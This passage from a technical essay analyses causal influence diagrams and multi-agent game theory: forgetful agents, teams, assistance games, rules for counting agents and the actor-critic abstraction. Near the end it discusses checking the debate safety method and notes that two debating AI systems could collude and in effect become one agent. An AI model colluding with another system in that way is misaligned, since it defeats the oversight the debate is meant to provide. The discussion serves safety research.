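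Strategic relevance assumes that agents choose well even in situations that never arise. Hammond and colleagues also define a wider kind of relevance for agents that only play best responses to one another. By that definition, the writer's rule is relevant to the reader's even when the reader sees the pick, because it determines which formats the reader ever sees. The two rules are then relevant to each other again, and the equilibrium worth 1 is possible again.

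### Perfect recall, sufficient recall and forgetfulness

An agent has *perfect recall* if, at each of its decisions, it knows all its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them. It has *sufficient recall* if the relations of strategic relevance among its own decision rules form no cycle. Fox and colleagues call an agent without perfect recall *forgetful* if it has a separate rule for each of the decisions concerned. They distinguish this from absent-mindedness, in which an agent cannot tell whether it has already made a decision and uses the same rule each time.

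These properties depend on who owns the decisions. If the writer and the reader are two agents, each has only one decision, so there is perfect recall whether or not the reader sees the writer's pick. If one agent owns both decisions, it has perfect recall only if the reader sees the pick. Otherwise it has neither perfect nor sufficient recall. It then counts as forgetful, even if it never stored anything, because what it knows at one decision is not available at the other.

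An agent can have sufficient recall without perfect recall. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an agent sees a random event and makes a choice, then makes a second choice knowing only the first. It lacks perfect recall because it has forgotten the event. But given the first choice, the event doesn't affect which second choice is best, so the agent's two decision rules don't each depend on the other.

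If every agent in a game has sufficient recall, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which agents randomise independently at each decision. Fox and colleagues add that if the game's decision rules form no circle, whoever owns them, the game has an equilibrium without any randomising. Requiring sufficient recall might also repair the grouping rule, because a single owner of the writer and the reader has it only when the reader can see the writer's pick.

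### A forgetful agent with no equilibrium

A forgetful agent with no opponent always has an optimal set of decision rules, but with an opponent there may be no equilibrium in independent decision rules. Fox and colleagues show this with a version of matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if their choices match, and Bob wins 1 from Alice if they differ. Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, when he no longer remembers what he submitted. If his two moves differ, he forfeits and loses 1.

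Suppose there were an equilibrium in which Bob plays heads with probability p in advance and with probability q on the day. Alice cannot always play the same side, because Bob would then choose the opposite side twice and she would want to switch. She must therefore randomise, which she will do only if Bob is as likely to play heads twice as tails twice:

pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives p + q = 1.

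Bob's wins and losses then cancel out whenever his two moves agree. His expected payoff is minus the probability that they disagree, which is p² + (1 − p)² and so at least 1/2. But Bob could get at least 0 by choosing the side that Alice plays less often and playing it both times. He always has a reason to change his rules, so there is no equilibrium. (This is a shortened form of the published proof.)

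The usual proof that equilibria exist requires a mixture of best responses to be a best response too, and this fails when Bob randomizes each of his two moves separately. If Alice tosses a fair coin, heads twice and tails twice are both best responses for Bob, and each is worth 0. If he tosses a fair coin separately for each move, he forfeits half the time and his payoff falls to −1/2.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter chooses a direction before the whistle, forgets that choice, and chooses again before kicking. It also proves that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is computationally hard.

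Suppose that Bob's two moves belong to two agents who share his payoff (this variation is the author's own). Each agent has one decision, so no agent is forgetful and an equilibrium must exist. In one equilibrium, all three players toss fair coins and the two Bobs get −1/2. Neither Bob can do better by changing strategy alone, because the other matches its move only half the time whatever it plays. In another equilibrium, all three always play heads. The Bobs lose every time, but neither gains by switching alone, because that would mean a forfeit. Two owners can get stuck in either equilibrium, though a single owner would abandon both.

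### Coordinating through a random draw

Bob can solve his problem by tossing one coin before the game and using the result for both moves. He then plays heads twice half the time and tails twice half the time, and never forfeits. If Alice also tosses a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy, and both get 0.

A *mixed policy* is a probability distribution over complete sets of deterministic rules. A *behavioural policy* instead randomises independently at each decision. Every MAID has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies, even if its agents are forgetful.

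Fox and colleagues show the difference in the graph by adding a node for the initial draw, with arrows to all of Bob's decisions, and treating it as another decision that he owns. To use the draw, Bob has to know its result at both decisions, even though he cannot remember his earlier move. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed policies out of their analysis because they regard such coordination as a form of memory. The components of a real system can coordinate this way only if they can share something like a random seed.

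The draw helps Bob only because he has an opponent who would exploit a predictable move. Fox and colleagues prove that, when everyone else's rules are fixed, a forgetful agent can do at least as well with deterministic rules as with randomised ones. So a single owner of the writer and the reader gains nothing from a draw, because it can do no better than setting both to format 1.

Several agents can also share a random draw. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a set of deterministic rules, one for each decision, and recommends the rules for each agent's own decisions to that agent. No agent can expect to gain by disobeying, given what it can infer from its recommendation. In the graph, the mediator's draw is a chance node with a fixed distribution, whereas a single agent chooses the distribution of its own draw.

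The writer and the reader are still two separate owners when a mediator advises them. The mediator could recommend format 1 to both every time, which gives a payoff of 2. It could also recommend format 0 to both every time. Neither agent would then gain by disobeying alone, and they have no way to switch to format 1 together. Correlated equilibria of the job can have any expected payoff from 2/3 to 2, which are also the lowest and highest payoffs of the ordinary equilibria.

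With private information, the timing of the mediator's recommendations matters. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, Alice is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and sends Bob a costless signal before he decides whether to offer her a job. Under every correlated equilibrium, Bob never hires her, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 6. Suppose instead that the mediator waits until Alice knows her type, and tells her which signal will get her hired only if she is hard-working. A lazy Alice then has to guess, and succeeds half the time. Bob now does better by hiring Alice whenever she sends the right signal, and the expected payoffs rise to 3.5 for Alice and 6.5 for Bob.

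### Teams

Economists studied groups with a shared payoff long before MAIDs existed. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. He places team theory between the theory of individual decisions and game theory. The writer and the reader are a team in this sense, even if they are separate agents.

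Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams* distinguishes an optimal joint rule from one that is only *person-by-person satisfactory*. An optimal joint rule gives the team the highest expected payoff available with its information. A joint rule is person-by-person satisfactory if no member can raise the team's payoff by changing only its own part. This is the same as a Nash equilibrium between members with identical payoffs. When neither component sees the other's pick, the job has three person-by-person satisfactory rules, and only format 1 for both is optimal.

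In 1962, Radner proved that the two standards coincide for some teams whose members choose from a continuous range and act without seeing one another's choices. The payoff has to be smooth and strictly concave in all the choices together, which means it curves downwards in every direction. The job's payoff does not meet this condition, because it is a straight line in a alone and in b alone but curves upwards when both increase together.

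For comparison, suppose the writer chooses a number x, the reader chooses a number y, and their shared payoff is −(x − y)² − (x − 1)². Neither sees the other's number, and each decision rule is strategically relevant to the other. The reader's best response is y = x, and the writer's is x = (y + 1)/2. Both hold only at x = y = 1, which is also what a single owner would choose. So the number of owners may matter when there is a circle between two decision rules, but it doesn't always.

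*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (2005) brought this theory into influence diagrams. Detwarasiti and Shachter note that one can treat a team that shares information incompletely either as an individual with imperfect recall or as a game between players with identical payoffs, and they take the first approach. Sharing may be incomplete because members act in parallel, because keeping records is impractical, or because someone wants to give some members simple instructions.

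The optimum can be hard to find, so *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* also uses *stable solutions*, which combine optimality with equilibrium. A procedure called Strategy Improvement searches for them. Stability can apply to individual decisions or to sets of decisions. In the job, format 0 for both is stable if only one decision can change at a time, but not if both can change together.

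Suppose a third component, a checker, must also pick the same format, with the same payoffs if all three match and nothing otherwise. If all three use format 0, switching only two of them to format 1 earns nothing. An agent that owned only the writer's and reader's decisions therefore could not gain by switching them, just as two separate agents could not. To reach format 1, it would also need to own the checker's decision (the author's own example).

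### Teams with an opponent

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, extended the idea to a team facing an adversary. Their solution is the best play for team members who share a goal but cannot correlate their choices. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) describes it as also fitting a single agent that controls several resources unable to communicate with one another. Such an equilibrium always exists, and Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, extends this result to certain games with infinitely many strategies.

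A team always has an equilibrium, even when forgetful Bob has none, and the two Bobs show why (again, the calculation is the author's own). If Alice plays heads, they win with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and if she plays tails, they win with probability pq. The smaller of these is never more than 1/4, so the most they can guarantee with independent rules is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, which they achieve by tossing separate fair coins. If Alice also tosses a fair coin, no single player can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium for two Bobs. It is not an equilibrium for a single Bob, who would change both moves at once and get 0.

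The order of commitment also matters. The Bobs can guarantee only −1/2 if Alice responds to their rules, but they can get 0 against any rule she commits to first. In ordinary two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these two values are equal. The lecture notes for *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) point out that this equality can fail for teams that cannot correlate their choices. They compare such teams with teams that can agree on a random draw before play and teams that can also communicate privately during play. The team's payoff tends to rise from each arrangement to the next. Bob's values are −1/2, 0 and 0, because he learns nothing worth communicating during play.

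### When a team and a forgetful agent are the same

A team and a forgetful agent face the same mathematical problem if both choose from the same combinations of decision rules and rank them by the same expected payoff. The team members must therefore agree on what they want and on how likely things are. The team and the agent must also have the same information at each decision and the same ways of randomising, and the team must choose its rules jointly. Under these conditions, the writer and the reader can be modelled as a two-member team or as one forgetful agent without changing the problem.

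The equivalence fails if team members choose their rules separately. Then the team's possible outcomes include every person-by-person satisfactory rule, and the two components can end up at format 0. It also fails if only one description allows a shared random draw. Fox and colleagues consider it more natural for a single agent to randomise when it reaches a decision, whereas team members could easily agree on a random seed before they start. If the two Bobs choose their rules jointly, giving them the seed but not the single Bob would reverse the usual advantage of having one owner.

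Game theorists can also remove the difference between one owner and two by analysing one forgetful agent as if it were several. In the *multiselves* equilibria that Tewolde and colleagues study, the agent's choice at each decision must be a best response to its choices at the others, and it cannot change several choices together. A single owner of the writer and the reader then has the same three equilibria as two owners. Someone who calls the pair one agent and uses multiselves equilibria can therefore make the same predictions as someone who calls it two agents. They disagree about behaviour only if the first also claims that the owner can coordinate its decisions.

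In practice, a single owner may not always be able to do this. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a highly distributed agent that has to act in one place before it learns what happened in another. The computation is also demanding. Deciding whether a forgetful agent without opponents can reach a given payoff is NP-complete when the answer must be very precise, so probably no fast method works in every case. If each decision has a limited number of options, an algorithm can quickly find rules that changing any one decision would barely improve. For the writer and the reader, those rules could be format 0 for both.

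## When does the grouping rule give the wrong number of agents?

The grouping rule treats each connected piece of a graph as one agent. The resulting count is correct only if Assumption 1 holds, and Kenton and colleagues regard this assumption as less benign than their other four. They give two examples that violate it: in one, the method finds one agent where there are two, and in the other, it misses an agent. The rule can also merge two opponents into one agent or split one agent into two.

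### Partners who share a utility: the assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ describing what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither is written into the rules.

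In one of their examples, the person wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The robot sees them and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The person's two items are worth little in themselves, but the robot can use them to decide what to make.

Kenton and colleagues draw a version in which the person and the robot make two decisions each. The person's decisions take θ into account, while the robot's depend only on what the person has done. All four decisions affect a single utility node, U.

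The tests for terminal edges give the same result for all four decisions. U has no children, so the own-sake test has nothing to cut, and all four decision rules respond to the way U is calculated. If the experimenter stops U from depending on anything the person or the robot does, all four stop responding. A terminal edge therefore runs from the mechanism of U to each decision rule. These edges form one connected piece, which Algorithm 2 colours as one agent. Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph from Algorithm 1 is correct, so the error arises only in the colouring.

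The merger is harmless for some purposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar one to simplify the computation. They prove that any assistance game can be turned into a problem with a single actor, a coordinator who sees whatever both players see and gives each of them a rule for the next move. The person's rule specifies an action for each possible θ. The coordinator can earn any reward that the person and the robot can earn together. This makes the best pair of strategies much easier to find than in most games where several actors have private information.

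But that pair is only what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding it is not the same as solving the game, because a real robot also has to deal with coordination problems. The following calculation for the office supplies example is the author's own and assumes that all values of θ are equally likely. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes two staples if θ is below 41/92, two paperclips if it is above 51/92, and one of each if it is in between. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each to match. The expected reward is about 69.3.

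In another equilibrium, the person reverses the code, making two staples to ask for paperclips and two paperclips to ask for staples, and the robot interprets the request correctly. If either changed strategy alone, the robot would make the wrong items. The expected reward is about 68.3, and the loss is small because the person makes only two items. Still, a single agent making both players' decisions would not choose this equilibrium, while two separate agents might never leave it.

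A shared variable causes the merger; shared interests alone would not. Suppose the job pays the writer and the reader through two separate accounts, each with the original payoff table (again the author's own example). The experimenter can reverse the writer's table and leave the reader's unchanged. If the components are two agents, only the writer's rule responds, and the graph splits into two pieces. If one agent owns both decisions and values the sum of the accounts, both rules respond to both tables, and the graph stays in one piece. The grouping rule is right in both cases, but only because the experimenter can change the two payoffs independently.

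### Opponents who care about the same variable

That condition often fails for agents that simply like or dislike some outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues leave utilities out of the graph, so the two agents in their example, who have opposite wishes about the number of bicycles, share a single node for that number.

The grouping rule fails on that graph. (The rest of this example is the author's own working.) Suppose there are five bicycles. A builder can add one, and a scrapper, who wants as few as possible, can remove one. Both act. If the experimenter reverses the effects, so that building removes a bicycle and scrapping adds one, both stop. Both agents' decision rules therefore respond to the mechanism for the number of bicycles. That number has no children, and neither agent responds to its mechanism once the agent's own choice no longer affects the number. The edges from that mechanism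 to the two decision rules are both terminal, and the method colours the two opponents as one agent.

The same happens with two chess players if the result of the game is the only outcome in the graph. Both players' moves respond to what counts as a win, so the method groups the two players into one agent.

Algorithm 1 records only whether a decision rule responds, but the experimenter has also seen which way it moved. Suppose the experimenter lets the builder alone determine the number of bicycles: six if it acts and four if it doesn't. The builder acts, but the scrapper, given the same choice, does not. No single owner could make both choices, because the first means preferring six bicycles to four and the second means the opposite.

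*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a way to record the direction. It replaces utility nodes with target variables and measures how well some utility function over those targets predicts a system's choices. For the mouse and its cheese, only three functions matter: one that favours getting the cheese, one that favours missing it, and one that is indifferent. The method also fits a parameter β, which is positive if the system pursues high values of a given utility function and negative if it pursues low ones.

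If the utility is the number of bicycles, a builder who always builds and a scrapper who always scraps both score log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options (calculated here from the published definition). The score alone doesn't distinguish them, but β is positive for the builder and negative for the scrapper. A grouping rule that never joined decisions with opposite signs of β would separate these opponents, but not the person from the robot or the writer from the reader, because partners have the same sign.

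### One agent counted as two

The rule makes the opposite error, counting one agent as two, when an agent pursues two goals through unconnected decisions. For example, a controller might run two unrelated data-processing jobs. Assumption 1 excludes such cases. The extra agent makes no difference as long as the jobs stay unrelated.

Whether two jobs have one controller or two can matter if someone later connects the jobs. In the author's own example, each job can run fast, for a payoff of 3, or slowly, for a payoff of 2. Both jobs run fast whether there is one controller or two. An engineer then moves them to the same disk, where running one job fast reduces the other job's payoff by 2.

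| First job | Second job | First job's payoff | Second job's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| fast | slow | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| slow | fast | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| slow | slow | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Two controllers that each value only their own job still run their jobs fast, because running fast adds 1 to a controller's payoff whatever the other does. A single controller that values both jobs slows both down and gets 4 instead of 2. An engineer who relied on the earlier count of two agents would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

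If the experimenter repeats the tests after the move, the method gives the right number of agents. A single controller's two decisions now respond to both payoffs, while each of two separate controllers responds only to its own. No experiment on the original graph could have shown this difference, because Assumption 5 lets the experimenter change how a variable depends on its existing parents but not add new parents.

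### Agents that the method overlooks

In the second published example that breaks Assumption 1, a red agent's decision affects a blue agent's utility but not the red agent's own utility. The blue agent's decision affects the red agent's utility. Kenton and colleagues report that the method recognises the blue agent but labels the red agent's decision and utility as chance nodes.

The writer and the reader have this structure if we change their payoffs (the author's own version). The reader gets 1 if the two picks match. The writer gets 1 if the reader picks format 1, whatever the writer picked. Neither sees the other's pick, but the reader can learn the writer's habits. A far-sighted writer would always pick format 1 so that the reader would learn to pick it too.

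The tests don't detect this plan if the writer knows that the reader's rule is fixed. In that case, the writer's pick has no effect on its own payoff. If the experimenter reverses the writer's payoffs, so that it earns 1 when the reader picks format 0, the writer has no reason to change. The method finds no terminal edge into the writer's rule. The output is:

| Variable | True role | Label from the method |
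|---|---|---|
| Writer's pick | decision | chance |
| Writer's payoff | utility | chance |
| Reader's pick | decision | decision |
| Reader's payoff | utility | utility |

An engineer looking at this graph would see one agent, the reader, in an environment that happens to supply files in format 1, because the graph leaves out the component that is steering the reader.

The mechanised graph still contains a path from the writer's rule to the reader's rule, then through the reader's pick to the writer's payoff. Kenton and colleagues note a similar path in their own example, but their assumptions about rationality exclude agents that exploit it. They leave open which agents learn to influence their utility in this way and how to extend Algorithm 2 to cover them.

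Jørgensen and colleagues define *first mover rationality*, which would fit the writer. An agent with this kind of rationality chooses its rule on the assumption that the other agents will then play best responses, so it needs a belief about which variables are agents and what they want. If the writer reasons this way and still expects the reader to adapt, even during the test, it switches to format 0 when its payoffs are reversed. The edge then appears, and it is terminal. Whether the method identifies the writer as an agent therefore depends on what the writer believes about the reader, which the graph does not show.

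If each component's pick affected only the other's payoff, the method would find no agents. For example, when two neighbours water each other's plants, neither can help their own plants by watering differently while the other's rule stays fixed, so all four variables become chance nodes. This result is reasonable for neighbours who meet once and care only about their own plants, since nothing they want depends on what they do, but it is wrong for neighbours who keep watering because each knows the other would otherwise stop.

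### Separating partners by sufficient recall

Kenton and colleagues hope to change the colouring step to handle agents with a shared utility. They suggest that a condition involving sufficient recall, which rules out circles among one agent's decision rules, might tell such agents apart. They don't write out a new rule, so the version tested here is the author's own. It starts with the groups from Algorithm 2. If the decision rules in a group depend on one another in a circle, it splits that group into the fewest smaller groups that each contain no circle.

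One decision cannot form a circle by itself, so giving every decision its own agent always satisfies sufficient recall. Without the words "as few as possible", the rule would therefore allow a learning system that makes two choices in succession to count as two agents.

The table shows the results for the systems discussed so far.

| System | True number of agents | Grouping rule | With the recall condition |
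|---|---|---|---|
| Writer and reader, neither sees the other's pick, two owners | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, one owner | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Writer and reader, reader sees the pick, two owners | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, one owner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assistance game | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Assistance game in which the robot also sees θ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Builder and scrapper, acting at the same time | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chess players | 2 | 1 | 1 |
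| Alice and forgetful Bob | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The original grouping rule always gives one agent. Under the repaired rule, the result for the writer and the reader depends only on whether the reader sees the writer's pick. If the reader doesn't see it, each one's decision rule depends on the other's, and the condition separates them into two agents. If the reader does see it, only the writer's decision rule depends on the reader's, so they still count as one agent. The number of owners makes no difference in either case.

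The assistance game is its best case. Suppose the person moves first in each of two rounds and both players remember every earlier move. The test for strategic relevance then gives the following dependencies.

| Decision | Rules that can matter for choosing it well |
|---|---|
| Person's first | robot's first, person's second, robot's second |
| Robot's first | person's first, person's second, robot's second |
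| Person's second | robot's second |
| Robot's second | person's first, person's second |

The robot has to know the person's rules because it cannot see θ. Two staples mean that the person wants staples if they make what they want, but the opposite if the code is reversed. The firm in the job market example has to know the worker's rule for the same reason. The person also has to predict how the robot will respond. The person's first rule and the robot's first rule therefore depend on each other, as do their second rules, so the four decisions cannot form one group.

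Only one way of dividing the four decisions into two groups leaves no circle in either group. It puts the person's two decisions in one group and the robot's two in the other. The person's first rule depends on the person's second but not the reverse, and the same holds for the robot. Applying the condition therefore gives both the right number of agents and the right owner for each decision, without requiring information about which decisions came from the person.

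The grouping rule gets this case right only because the robot can't see θ. If an engineer lets the robot see θ, the robot no longer needs to interpret the person's moves. Every decision rule then depends only on later ones, the circles disappear, and the grouping rule counts the person and the robot as one agent again, even though nothing else about them has changed.

### Where the recall condition fails

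Partners who act in turn and see everything always stay merged, however many there are. This is often harmless, because rational partners with a shared payoff choose as well in that situation as a single owner would. The error is serious for the chess players. Each player sees all the earlier moves, so no circle forms, and the condition leaves White and Black merged as one agent with apparently contradictory goals. The condition separates the builder from the scrapper only because they act at the same time.

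The opposite error occurs with forgetful agents. Forgetful Bob is one agent, but his two rules depend on each other, so applying the condition gives two agents.

This is difficult to repair because the graph of a forgetful agent and the graph of a team can have the same circles, so a test based only on circles must result in the same number of agents for both.

Sufficient recall also assumes that an agent has a separate rule for each decision, but some agents use one rule many times. Fox and colleagues discuss the absent-minded driver, a standard example from game theory. Leaving a motorway at the first exit gives a payoff of 0, leaving at the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. The driver cannot tell the exits apart, so must use the same rule at both. The best rule is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

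A modeller could give each exit its own rule so that the recall condition applies. The two rules would depend on each other, and applying the condition would give two drivers. The first would drive on and the second would leave, for a payoff of 4, three times what the real driver can expect (the author's own comparison). This also matters for reinforcement learning, because agents often learn a single rule and apply it at every step without remembering earlier steps.

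Finally, the smallest number of groups doesn't always determine which agent owns each decision. In another of the author's examples, the writer and the reader pick without seeing each other, and a checker then sees both picks and makes its own choice for the same payoff. The writer and the reader have to be in different groups, but the checker can join either one without creating a circle. The condition gives two agents but doesn't determine which of them owns the checker's decision, and the checker could equally be a third agent.

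### Later work

None of the later works discussed here gives a better colouring rule. Fox and colleagues analyse games in which the modeller has already named the owners. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the modeller proposes a set of decisions and the measure scores how well a utility function predicts them, but the paper gives no method for dividing decisions among agents.

Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the colouring step. They define an agent as a single mechanism node that responds rationally to some utility function, so the writer and the reader start out as two agents even if one controller sets both formats. This division always satisfies sufficient recall. They then decide whether to merge agents by checking whether a simpler one-agent model would predict the same behaviour.

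## When can several agents be described as one?

Two models of the same system can be equally accurate even if one contains two agents and the other, which is less detailed, contains only one. In the actor-critic setup from reinforcement learning, for example, the actor picks the action that the critic scores highest, and the critic's goal is to predict the reward. Neither component aims to maximize reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

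### The actor-critic puzzle

In Kenton and colleagues' two-agent graph, the actor's action A affects the state of the world S, which affects the reward R. The critic's decision is its list of scores, Q. As before, the actor's utility Y is the score of the chosen action, and the critic's utility W depends on how close Y is to R.

In this graph, neither agent has a reason to influence the state. The actor can influence it, but the state has no effect on Y. The critic's utility depends on the state through the reward, but no arrow leads from the critic's scores to the state. Yet in practice the system steers the world towards states that bring reward.

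In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the actor-critic to question whether influence diagrams give reliable answers about incentives. According to Kenton and colleagues, he objected that a modeller could reasonably draw a graph in which the critic is the only agent and the actor's choice is a chance node. Neither the state nor the reward is then on a directed path from the critic's decision to its utility. The usual criterion for a single agent therefore implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, which is false.

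Kenton and colleagues attribute the problem to the graph, which leaves out the actor's decision and utility. Their discovery method would have found both. But the corrected graph doesn't explain the system's behaviour either, because the criterion applies only to graphs with one agent. They write that a version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic.

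They also draw a coarser graph with three variables, A → S → R, in which the action is the only decision and the reward is the only utility.

| Graph | Decisions | Utilities | Is the state on a path from a decision to its owner's utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | A (actor), Q (critic) | Y (actor), W (critic) | no |
| Critic as the only agent | Q | W | no |
| One coarse agent | A | R | yes |

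The coarse graph gives the right answer about incentives. Kenton and colleagues call it an accurate but less detailed description of the same system, though they don't argue for this. A commenter on their summary, working from a textbook version of the algorithm, similarly thought that a single agent was the best model, with the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind the action.

### What the simpler model has to predict

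Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument. They compare a detailed mechanised model with a simpler one and ask whether the simpler one makes correct predictions. To make the comparison, the modeller has to specify how to translate between them:

- The *variable alignment* matches each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed model. No detailed variable can have two matches, and some may have none.
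- The *value mappings* translate the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones.
- The *intervention mappings* translate settings of the detailed mechanism nodes into settings of the simple ones. They can leave some settings untranslated.

The simple model is a *mechanised abstraction* of the detailed one if every intervention with a translation has the same results in both. A game can have several equilibria, so "the same results" means that the two models produce the same set of possible probability distributions once the modeller has translated the values. This must hold for interventions on any combination of the simple model's mechanisms, and for no intervention at all. A mechanised abstraction is *strong* if every setting of a mechanism in the simple model is the translation of some setting in the detailed model.

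For the actor-critic, the alignment matches the action, state and reward with their namesakes and leaves out Q, Y and W. The translations leave all values unchanged. Suppose there is a good state, which pays a reward of 1, and a bad state, which pays 0. Action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The critic scores the actions 0.2 and 0.7, so the actor picks action 1. A single agent that wanted reward would do the same. The table shows what happens after various interventions. (The author chose the numbers and calculated the results from the published equations.)

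| Intervention | Critic's scores for actions 0 and 1 | Actor's action | Expected reward | Action in the one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Swap the two probabilities | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Pay 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good one | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Make both changes | 0.3 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Force action 0 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
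| Swap the probabilities but freeze the critic's scores | 0.2 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | no translation |

More generally, let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities of reaching the good state with actions 0 and 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward of 1 in the bad and the good state. In both models, the system takes action 1 exactly when

s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀ ≤ s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀.

The two sides are the expected rewards of the two actions. In the detailed model, the critic computes them and the actor compares them, while in the coarse model one agent does both. This is the core of Jørgensen and colleagues' proof of Proposition 17, which states that the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction and that its one agent plays a best response with the reward as its utility.

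The last row of the table shows how the discovery method can find two agents in the same system. That method tests the actor with the critic's rule fixed, whereas the abstraction lets the critic adapt, and the actor then follows the new scores. Both models are accurate, but they describe different experiments. The one-agent model has no node for the critic, so an engineer worried that somebody might tamper with the scores needs the two-agent model.

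Proposition 17 also depends on how the critic scores actions that the actor doesn't take. The critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the chosen action, so a wrong score for the other action doesn't lower it. In the published equations, the critic scores both actions correctly. But suppose the critic has learned only from the actor's past choices, and the actor has always taken action 0 (the author's own example). The critic might correctly score that action at 0.2 but wrongly score the untried action at 0. The actor then has no reason to switch, and the critic has no reason to change its scores. The pair gets 0.2 where a single agent would get 0.7, so the one-agent model makes the wrong prediction. Designers usually make such systems try other actions occasionally, which corrects these errors.

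### Ruling out a collective agent

A safety researcher may want to show that a group of components does not form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this type, Proposition 16. It concerns a strong mechanised abstraction in which one variable stands for the joint behaviour of a group. That variable is not a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose behaviour changes with the other mechanisms, if two conditions hold:

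- Each component's mechanism is independent, so that it has the same setting whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The value mappings lose no information about what the group observes, so that different observations remain different in the simple model.

Because the abstraction is strong, every setting of the other mechanisms in the simple model results from some intervention on the detailed model. The components keep the same rules under all of these interventions, so they respond to any given observation in the same way. The translation to the simple model keeps different observations distinct, so the group's rule in that model is also the same for every setting, which means the group never adapts. For example, if each of a hundred rocks happens to be the right size to block its own pipe, the rocks do not form an agent that blocks pipes, however they are grouped.

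The condition about observations is necessary because a fixed rule can otherwise look adaptive. For example, a component might always save text in format 0 and images in format 1, while the simple model records only that a file arrived. If the share of images rises from 10% to 90%, so does the share of files saved in format 1. In the simple model, the component then seems to have changed its decision rule, although it has not.

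Proposition 16 does not apply to the actor-critic, because the actor's rule responds to the critic's. This would hold even if an engineer froze the critic's scores. The pair would then stop adapting to the world, but the actor would still follow different scores if it received them, so its mechanism would not be independent. The proposition therefore fails to identify some groups that are not collective agents. It is better suited to pipelines whose components are all frozen.

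Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this one to check *debate*, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other. The two must be real opponents, so the method could fail if they colluded and in effect became one agent with its own goal. For now, the proposition offers little help with debaters in training, because they adapt to each other and to whoever judges them.

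### The writer and the reader

The actor and the critic count as one agent in the coarse model even though their utilities differ. The writer and the reader have the same utility, but whether they count as one agent depends on how they reason. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a game that has the writer and reader's payoff table. The simple model has one payoff and one decision, whose value is a pair of picks.

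Suppose first that each component plays a best response and uses only deterministic rules. The detailed model then has two solutions, format 0 for both components and format 1 for both. The simple model has only the second, so the two models have different sets of results and the simple one is not an abstraction of the detailed one. Allowing random rules doesn't change this, because it only adds the equilibrium worth 2/3 to the detailed model.

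Unlike in the actor-critic, the arrows between the writer's and the reader's decision rules run both ways. Each rule depends on the other, so the system can have several solutions. In the published actor-critic equations, the actor's rule depends on the critic's, but the critic's depends only on the world, so that system has one solution.

The result changes if both components use first mover rationality, where each picks a format assuming that the other will respond as well as it can. The writer expects the reader to match its pick. Format 0 would then yield 1 and format 1 would yield 2, so the writer picks format 1. The reader picks format 1 for the same reason. Format 1 for both is now the only solution in both models, and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the pair can be viewed as a collective agent.

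This conclusion needs an extra assumption about ties (the argument is the author's own). Suppose the job gives a reward of 2 whenever the picks match. Each component's expected reward is now 2 for either format. If the writer breaks the tie with format 0 and the reader with format 1, the reward is 0, which would never happen with a single agent. Giving both the rule "choose 0 in a tie" solves this case but fails for a job that gives a reward of 2 when the picks differ. The components need a shared ranking of pairs of picks, so that both aim for the same pair.

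The one-agent model also can't predict what happens when an engineer interferes with only one component, because its single decision covers both picks. Suppose the engineer forces the reader to use format 0. If the writer moves first and still expects the reader to adapt, it picks format 1, and the payoff is 0. An agent that made both decisions and knew about the change would have the writer pick format 0, for a payoff of 1. Treating the pair as one agent would therefore give the wrong prediction for a faulty reader (again, the author's own working).

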